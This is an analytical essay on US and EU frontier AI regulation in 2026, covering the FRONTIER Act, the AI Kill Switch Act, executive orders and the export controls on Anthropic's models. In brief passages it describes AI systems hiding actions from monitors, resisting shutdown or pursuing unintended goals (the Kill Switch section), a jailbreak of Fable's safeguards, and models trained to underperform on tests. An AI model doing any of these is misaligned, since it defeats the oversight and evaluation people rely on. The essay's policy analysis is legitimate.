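Congress had passed no frontier AI safety law by December 2026. The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that draft in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the bill supplies the text for one part of the draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House sent the bill to committee the day it was introduced.

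The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the ones below it:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each model by the day of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register |
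| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Larkspur would be in the lowest tier because its model is at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. It would have to publish a report and disclose incidents, but it would not need an auditor or a place on the register.

The bill requires verifiers, not developers, to have a licence. The yearly audit checks whether a company followed its own safety framework. A verifier has the harder task of judging whether the framework is good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To get a licence, a verifier must submit its methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must find every element of its plan adequate. The Under Secretary must withdraw a verifier's licence if models it has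 verified turn out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

A developer can release a model without waiting for the verifier. The penalties apply to companies that refuse an assessment, deny access or mislead officials, not to those that receive a bad assessment. The bill therefore requires audits but stops short of licensing developers. A bad assessment would still hurt a developer, because it must publish the report within 30 days and large customers might refuse to buy a model that had failed. Verifiers could lose their licences for being too lenient, so they would have good reason to be strict. The bill protects verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes, whereas Ball's plan gave legal protection to developers.

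Registration works much as it does in the ladder. A large developer may not build or run a frontier model without a current statement on file, but the bill gives officials no power to reject a proper one. The penalty is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a company that has spent $1 billion on AI could easily pay.

The bill's rule for changing thresholds would address Ball's complaint about SB 1047. The Under Secretary may raise but not lower the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. The office could therefore exempt more companies as training gets cheaper, but only Congress could extend the rules to smaller ones.

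The duties have no such protection. The Under Secretary would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, review them every year, and decide what counts as a substantial change to a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this rulemaking authority narrow. It covers only catastrophic risk, but the Under Secretary could still make the requirements much heavier. The major questions doctrine would probably stop the Under Secretary from requiring approval for releases, but not from adding to the list of required tests each year. The bill also has no expiry date.

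The Foundation for American Innovation praises the design, arguing that later legislation could overwrite the parts that depend on model size or training cost without breaking the rest of the framework. That is a sensible way to keep a law up to date, but it would worry a critic of licensing because it would also make an expansion easier to pass. A future Congress that wanted to cover Larkspur would need to change only a few numbers.

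### Emergency orders and the states

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The harm thresholds, 50 people or $1 billion, are the same as in Anthropic's draft bill. But instead of having to persuade a judge first, the Secretary acts and the company goes to court later:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without warning if the danger leaves no time. It lasts at most 45 days.
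2. The developer can ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written findings, and renew it for as long as fresh findings support it.
4. Only at the final stage can a court review the order, unless the developer makes a constitutional claim. The judge may overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

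These orders could reach Larkspur because they apply to every frontier developer, not just large ones. A provisional order, a final order and four renewals could last 495 days. At $3 million a month, that would cost Larkspur about $49.5 million of its remaining $60 million. The Secretary would have to justify each renewal, but a renewable stop order can still put a small company out of business, just as refusing it a licence can.

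Larkspur would not need approval to release its model and could go ahead unless the Secretary intervened. Still, the Secretary could order a model stopped, a power that no American AI safety statute now gives an official. The bill would also bar every other federal official, including the President, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure, and a developer could sue over any attempt.

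The bill would stop states from adding duties for developers on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws it has in mind. The list of blocked subjects includes certification, registration or "other approval" as a condition of building or releasing a model, so the bill appears to prevent states from requiring licenses to address catastrophic risk. The bill looks much like Volokh's proposed bargain, in which each side wins something.

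The bargain may not last. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add reporting duties and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The bill thus began to grow four months after its introduction, before any agency existed to lobby for growth, because an election had changed what Trahan, a Democrat, could hope to pass.

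### The kill switch bill

On the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill with a different approach, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. It would require large AI companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so after a serious incident. The bill would not require anyone to get approval before releasing a system.

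Its thresholds for an order are lower than those in the FRONTIER Act. An incident counts if an AI system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. It also counts if the system hides its actions from a monitor, resists a shutdown or enters a "loss-of-control scenario", which covers pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill sets no minimum harm for such a scenario. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but it has to obey in the meantime. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied.

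The federal bill would initially cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems whose computing cost more than $100 million, so Larkspur would be exempt. But the department must update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that, and the bill doesn't prohibit it from broadening them. Ball described the same drafting problem in SB 1047 two years earlier.

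His story about schools would also fit the loose definition of an incident. A union might argue that an AI tutor that keeps doing pupils' homework, against its operator's instructions, is pursuing an unintended goal. A court would probably expect something more serious, because the bill's examples include critical infrastructure and tampering with safety controls, and any order must be proportionate. Officials could still subpoena the company during the dispute. This bill has less to do with licensing than the FRONTIER Act does, but its text gives an agency more room to expand into new subjects.

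### The Senate talks and the next Congress

A third federal proposal would have gone furthest toward licensing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on talks between Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would have required developers to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. It would also have let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and let companies challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published the text and were still discussing how much power the government should have, so it is unclear whether developers would have needed approval before release or the government would only have had the power to intervene.

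The talks gained momentum and then stalled within three weeks. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could introduce one before the election. General support for regulation did not produce agreement on a text, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also cited President Trump's opposition.

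The November election had more effect on who would write the next bills than on which bills could become law. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. A strict bill can therefore become law in the next Congress only if many Republicans support it or Trump agrees to sign it.

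National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that hearings and demands for documents will come first. Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. The request is not law, but its deadline is shorter than the 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards and independent audits before release. If developers had to pass these audits, rather than just undergo them, auditors would have the power to approve or block releases.

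According to the National Law Review, federal preemption is also much less likely now, because Democrats mostly want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Critics would then face a federal law without the protection against state licensing that the original FRONTIER Act offered. Londono (2026) is more hopeful in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, and argues that the need to survive a veto could push Congress toward a light law that deals with the main dangers. That restraint depends on who is president, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

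### Europe started with stronger powers

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, while California was still amending SB 1047. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. The Commission itself can change the threshold, and it can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power it could first use in August 2026.

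That threshold would cover Larkspur's model. Larkspur could release the model in Europe without prior approval, but officials could later take it off the market. The original statute included that power, so the power is not an example of a small mandate that grew. An American critic can cite it only as a warning of what a legislature may adopt in one step.

Since then, the EU has both loosened and added to its rules. A 2026 amending law, the Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants from August 2026 to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, from August 2027 to August 2028. The same law banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Because the delayed duties remain in the statute, the delay is weaker evidence than a repeal would be against the claim that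 safety rules only grow. It does show that companies' complaints about cost can slow a regulator that already has its powers.

### Earlier laws or the incidents of 2026

Volokh's test is whether the first rule made the later ones more likely. It probably did for disclosure, registration and audits, because later legislators had to invent much less than Wiener did in 2024. New York and Congress both borrowed California's wording. The FRONTIER Act copies SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figures in its definition of catastrophe and its idea of a published safety framework.

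State laws also gave the federal government a reason to act that was unrelated to AI's dangers. According to CSIS, the federal government's stated goal is a national framework that can replace the patchwork of state laws and lower companies' costs. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that the June draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Ball's story leaves out this route, in which modest state laws create demand for a single federal law and supporters of regulation can ask for audits and emergency powers in exchange.

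The powers to stop a model have a different history, because the Senate draft had no earlier federal disclosure law to build on. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that the Senate talks began largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned over fears that AI was getting out of control. Stricter federal proposals also came before the lighter ones. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing in 2023, and a Senate bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, chips and rented computing.

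Lieu and Moran had written the kill switch bill before OpenAI disclosed that its models had been behind a cyberattack. The House text is stamped 13 July, about a week before that disclosure. The attack then drew attention to the bill, which Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported days after the disclosure. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu describes the attacks as a reason for urgency. The sulfanilamide deaths similarly ended years of delay for a drug bill.

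The two causes can also reinforce each other. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, so its audits would supply the evidence for emergency orders. A legislature that already had verifiers would find it easier to add emergency orders, though one with neither could still adopt both after a bad enough incident.

Ball's own mechanism is missing from this record. No regulator looking for work widened its mandate, and no profession used an AI safety office against its competitors. That is weak evidence against him, because the new offices have hardly had time to try. The rules that legislators enacted did become stricter from one state to the next, but none requires permission to release a model or to develop one:

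| Rule | Date and status | Highest rung | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Audit | Lost its new agency before the final vote |
| EU AI Act | In force, August 2024 | Notification, with power to withdraw a model later | Strong from the start |
| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | Disclosure | Down from SB 1047 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025 | Registration | Up from SB 53, but without its original release ban |
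| Illinois SB 315 | Passed, 2026 | Audit, from 2028 | Up from the RAISE Act |
| EU Omnibus | In force, July 2026 | No new rung | Later deadlines for high-risk uses, with added bans |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | September 2026 | Audit, through rules for those who check developers | Same rung as SB 315 |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, July 2026 | Audit, with emergency stop orders | Up for federal law, down for the states |
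| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill, July 2026 | Incident reports, with shutdown orders afterwards | Up, with definitions that officials can widen |
| Senate draft | Unpublished, September 2026 | Power to block releases | Up, but stalled |

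## How the US executive restricted model releases in 2026 without a licensing law

In June 2026, no AI safety law required permission for a release, but the federal government used export controls to force Anthropic to switch off two models, one of them for almost three weeks. It also got OpenAI to limit the release of a third model, apparently just by asking. Critics of early safety rules can cite these actions as the start of the licensing they feared, while supporters of a clear statute can attribute them to the lack of one.

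### Reporting duties, and a safety institute that changed its name

The federal government's earlier oversight was much lighter. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the weights against theft, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences. Larkspur would have had to report its planned model, but officials could not have stopped it.

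In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to require quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Clark had guaranteed that nobody would be able to take such powers back from governments, yet a new president removed these duties after less than fifteen months. He left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could try to restore them just as quickly.

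The Commerce Department had also set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study and test advanced models. The institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), relied on companies' cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that those agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company.

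In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a break with regulation. The centre would concentrate on national-security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on assessing foreign AI systems. It also became the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. This gave it more standing with companies, but it still had no power to demand a model or delay a release.

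A year later, the White House chose the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in codebreaking and electronic surveillance, to judge which models were dangerous. Its order doesn't mention CAISI, the office with the relevant experience. This counts against the version of the worry in which a respected safety office attracts new authority, because CAISI received no new authority.

### The voluntary process in Executive Order 14409

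Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. Much of it concerns the defence of government networks and critical infrastructure against hackers. Section 3 deals with new models, and it gave officials 60 days to design a process with four parts:

1. The director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model".
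2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development will qualify.
3. The developer may give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, which can then use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

This threshold depends on what a model can do, so it avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds. But Larkspur, which could calculate its own compute, can't run a secret test, so it would have to ask the government whether the process applied to its model. The 30 days also end with release to trusted partners, not to the public, so a company's ordinary customers might wait much longer.

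Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make reporting compulsory. Trump cited only his general authority under the Constitution and the laws, and participation was voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but they may still use any power they already have, which section 5 expressly preserves. This is narrower than the ban on such requirements that Liu described. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a company under pressure could not sue the government for ignoring section 3(c).

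Early reactions to the order differed over what it lacked. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought that it provided the framework for a workable system but should have made it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, raised what soon looked like the more urgent concern, that the order rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

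### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

In a letter that Anthropic received on 12 June, Lutnick ordered the company to get an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) republished. Fable 5 was on general sale. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was for a much smaller group of users.

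The restriction applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, because it could not screen out foreign users at short notice. American citizens therefore lost access to models that the letter had not forbidden them to use.

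Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it tell a particular company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain an item. The department can do this without publishing a rule for the whole industry.

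Both powers were old, but the department used them in new ways. According to Mondaq, officials had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule had covered model weights, but the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce it. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no source code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The department had also never before used a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to impose a licence requirement covering every foreigner.

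Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, discusses these "unprecedented" controls, drawing on his experience as a legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains why export law fits the case badly. Export rules regulate goods, software and information that cross a border, but Anthropic's weights stay in the United States while people around the world use the model through the cloud.

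### What officials feared, and how the ban ended

The letter gave no specific reason for the restrictions. According to Reddie, an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration also claimed Anthropic had not taken the concern seriously.

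Anthropic disputed the danger. It said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It added that if officials applied the same standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release anything new.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another explanation, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This explanation rests on a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the concern with the company. The government has not published evidence showing which account is right, so outsiders can't judge whether the order was a sensible precaution.

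Four members of the House, two from each party, asked in a letter of 18 June what tests the department had relied on, whether models still on sale had the same abilities, and whether the department had followed the consultation steps in the export statute (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced their own AI bills the following month.

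Legion, a small company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, sued the US government. It had built its work around Fable and claimed that losing the model threatened its survival. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

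The government relaxed the controls before any court ruled on them. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations or to its own foreign employees. In the letter, which Axios saw, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed offline until the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had also agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

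Legion then dropped its case, Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The department's new reading of export law therefore stood without a judge examining it.

### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners on the day Mythos became available again to approved organisations. OpenAI said it had shown the model to the government beforehand and, at the government's request, was starting with trusted partners whose participation it had "shared with the government". It called this a short-term step towards wider release while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Mondaq quotes this explanation without naming the company.

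Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described the partners as government-approved. Requiring officials to agree to each partner is closer to release approval than to disclosure, which only involves telling them who has access. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release to vetted partners.

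Nobody has publicly identified a legal order behind the request. But officials had just taken the best model of OpenAI's closest competitor off the market, so OpenAI had a strong reason to agree. Axios reported that OpenAI considered the reviews unsustainable.

### The framework that nobody published

Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary process. Just before the deadline, it was unclear how the reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether they would really be voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). The White House then invited AI companies to review its draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). After a meeting on 4 August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett,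 2026) reported that the plan would exempt lower-cost open models. That might help Larkspur, but a company that spends $180 million on training can't know whether its model counts as lower-cost until it sees the plan's text.

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* cited an official as saying that the framework was final. The White House had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it remained unpublished in mid-October. Keeping the tests secret makes some sense, since a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on purpose, but it is harder to justify withholding the rules on who must wait, for how long and with what right of appeal.

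The next public step was a milder one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement.

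Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives deadlines of the end of the year for an outside auditor and 31 January 2027 for board committee meetings and minimum standards for internal controls. On the regulatory ladder, these are voluntary independent audits. None of the published terms requires a company to wait for officials before releasing a model.

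Of all these measures, only Biden's reporting duties and the export controls legally compelled a company to do anything:

| Measure | Legal authority | What is confirmed | What is only reported or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duties, October 2023 | Defense Production Act | Text of the order, and its repeal in January 2025 | – |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | The president's general authority, with no particular statute named | Text of the order | Content of the classified tests |
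| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export Control Reform Act and a regulation on military intelligence | The restriction and Anthropic's shutdown | Amazon's warning, and the suspected Chinese access |
| Partial return of Mythos 5, 26 June | The same export powers | Anthropic's account that it could restore access for approved organisations | Who was on the list |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | None made public | OpenAI's statement that it acted at the government's request | Whether officials could veto partners |
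| End of the controls, 30 June | The same export powers | Announcements by Lutnick and Anthropic | Full terms of Anthropic's commitments |
| Testing framework, August | Executive Order 14409 | An official's word that it was final | Nearly all of its content |
| White House accord, 29 September | None, since it is voluntary | The signatories and their promises | Whether anyone will check them |

### Whether to call it licensing

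In an editorial republished by Mint, The Economist concluded that America "has started licensing AI releases" and was unlikely to stop. It described a new norm in which the government evaluates a model and a few trusted institutions get it before everyone else. It said officials were making up rules as they went along and bargaining with individual companies. It argued that politicians should decide how much risk to accept and then leave the testing to experts, perhaps through industry bodies under government supervision.

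Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. He explained that because the framework was secret, outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, and a ban on sharing would end that kind of help with safety testing.

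The Foundation for American Innovation also uses the phrase. In June, Ball called for a statute that would bind the government, which reflects a similar concern.

Of the two June episodes, only OpenAI's was de facto licensing in the usual sense of needing consent that no law requires. OpenAI faced no known requirement, yet it held back a finished model because officials asked. Anthropic faced a real licence requirement, with penalties, but the licence was for access by foreigners. It lost its American customers as well because it had no quick way to tell them from foreign ones.

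Several facts count against calling the whole system licensing. A licensing law normally sets conditions that every company can read and requires officials to give reasons when they refuse an application, but the June letter named one company and gave no reasons. A licence requirement also lasts until the law changes, whereas the department dropped this one after 18 days. The order of 2 June lets developers decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service treats the risk that major developers will do so as one of the order's weaknesses. In some ways a proper licence would have been better for Anthropic, because the company would have known beforehand what officials wanted.

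A clearer test would come if a developer released a covered model without offering it for review. If officials did nothing, the process would be voluntary in practice as well as in name, but if they threatened another export letter, every developer would know it needed their consent to release a model. So far, the strongest evidence for de facto licensing comes from a few weeks in June.

### Control over releases and control over builders

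These powers applied mainly to releases, and the government used them to decide who could use particular systems. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needed permission to train a new model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic could keep selling its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The Trojan horse argument ultimately predicts that the government will decide which companies can exist, and no official claimed that power.

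Export controls come closer to that power than the voluntary process does, because they also apply inside the company. Suppose that 12 of Larkspur's 40 employees are foreign nationals. A letter like Anthropic's would bar them from the model they were building, and the project would lose nearly a third of Larkspur's staff. Mondaq warns that, on a broad reading of the department's position, companies may need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems. A government that applied this reading to a model still in training could severely slow its development without refusing anyone permission to build.

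The same kind of letter could also stop Larkspur from publishing its weights. Foreigners can download anything posted publicly online, so a ban on giving them a model would in practice be a ban on publishing it, if the department could lawfully apply export controls in that way. Larkspur would also be harmed by not knowing at the start how long the order would last. It could survive 18 days, with running costs of about $1.8 million, but 18 months would use up most of its money, which is enough for 20 months.

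The government also gained influence over which customers could use a model, a power that none of the five regulatory tools describes. Only organisations on Lutnick's list could use Mythos 5, and the June order provides for officials to help choose trusted partners. A company left off such a list may be slower to find its own security flaws than a rival that is on it. Ball feared that established interests would use a regulator against competitors, and a list that one official can change at any time would be an obvious target for their lobbying.

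### The worry's best case

On one reading, the worry came true much faster than Ball expected, since he had thought the drift towards licensing might take ten or twenty years. On 2 June, Trump set up a voluntary safety process and said he did not intend to introduce licensing. Ten days later a developer needed a licence, and two weeks after that, its main competitor was limiting a release at the government's request.

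Lutnick also used the order's term for those who get early access, "trusted partners", when he let some companies have Mythos 5 again. OpenAI linked its own limited release to the process the order had called for. Anthropic promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Semafor. Anthropic had already limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April on its own initiative, but in June the government took part in deciding how such releases would work.

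Hoefer describes how this can become permanent. Each enforcement decision sets a precedent, the precedents begin to work like a rule, and a system of regulation may exist before anyone has designed it. This resembles Volokh's small changes, except that officials make them one company at a time and no legislature has to vote.

The Commerce Department's conduct also supports critics' prediction that agencies will read their statutes broadly. The department treated internet access as an export after telling companies for years that it was not. Courts have become more sceptical of such readings since Loper Bright, but this did not stop the department. Loper Bright rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress had exempted most decisions under the export statute from that Act. Legion could still argue that the department had exceeded its authority, but the order lasted only 18 days,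 and the dispute ended long before a judge could decide. Because courts take a year to apply Loper Bright, it offers almost no protection against such short orders.

Yet the order of events doesn't prove that the voluntary process caused the controls. The process didn't exist on 12 June, when officials still had seven weeks to design it. Lutnick cited a 2018 statute and an existing regulation, which he could have used even if Trump had never signed the order. The reported trigger was a warning from Amazon. By Volokh's test, the process probably made the controls on Anthropic at most slightly more likely.

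OpenAI's release is a less clear case. The order gave officials a plan for early access and partner selection, which would have made a staggered release easier to request. But the shutdown of Anthropic's models probably did more to persuade OpenAI than a promise of voluntary cooperation. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect industry's compliance with the order. If companies take part because they fear an export letter, the pressure comes from the older export power, and the order only provides a procedure for using it.

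### Powers that needed no safety regulator

On the other reading, refusing early rules did not protect the industry from this kind of control. By June 2026, Trump had repealed the federal reporting duties (in January 2025), Congress had passed no frontier AI safety law, and CAISI could not order a company to do anything. Federal law would have largely satisfied someone who had opposed every federal safety rule since 2023, yet the government still restricted two leading developers.

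These events also differ from the histories of drug and radio regulation, in which Congress gave officials power after disasters or a breakdown of order. In 2026, officials restricted releases before any catastrophe, using national-security powers that Congress had granted for other purposes. The risk that officials will use such powers grows as models become more capable, whether or not a safety office exists. The Federal Trade Commission is similarly using its existing authority over unfair and deceptive practices to investigate AI companies.

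A critic could reply, perhaps correctly, that the voluntary testing of earlier years had led officials to think they should inspect models before release. But Anthropic had spent weeks before Fable's launch testing its safeguards with the US government, and this gave it neither warning nor protection. The testing programme seems to have had little influence on the most important decision.

It is harder to say whether a clear law would have restrained the government. Anthropic wanted a law that let officials block unsafe models through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts, and complained that the order of 12 June met none of these standards. A law with a high harm threshold would probably have prevented an order based only on a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor flaws, but it would not necessarily have given Anthropic a quicker answer. Under the FRONTIER Act as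 introduced in July, a provisional order could last 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable was offline.

Such a law would also have to be drafted carefully to stop the executive from using its older powers to restrict model releases. The FRONTIER Act's bar on other federal restrictions covers only those based on imminent catastrophic risk, but in his letter Lutnick cited the risk that a foreign military would obtain the technology. A future secretary could cite that risk again unless Congress limited the use of export controls on AI models, and administrations of both parties have wanted to keep those controls.
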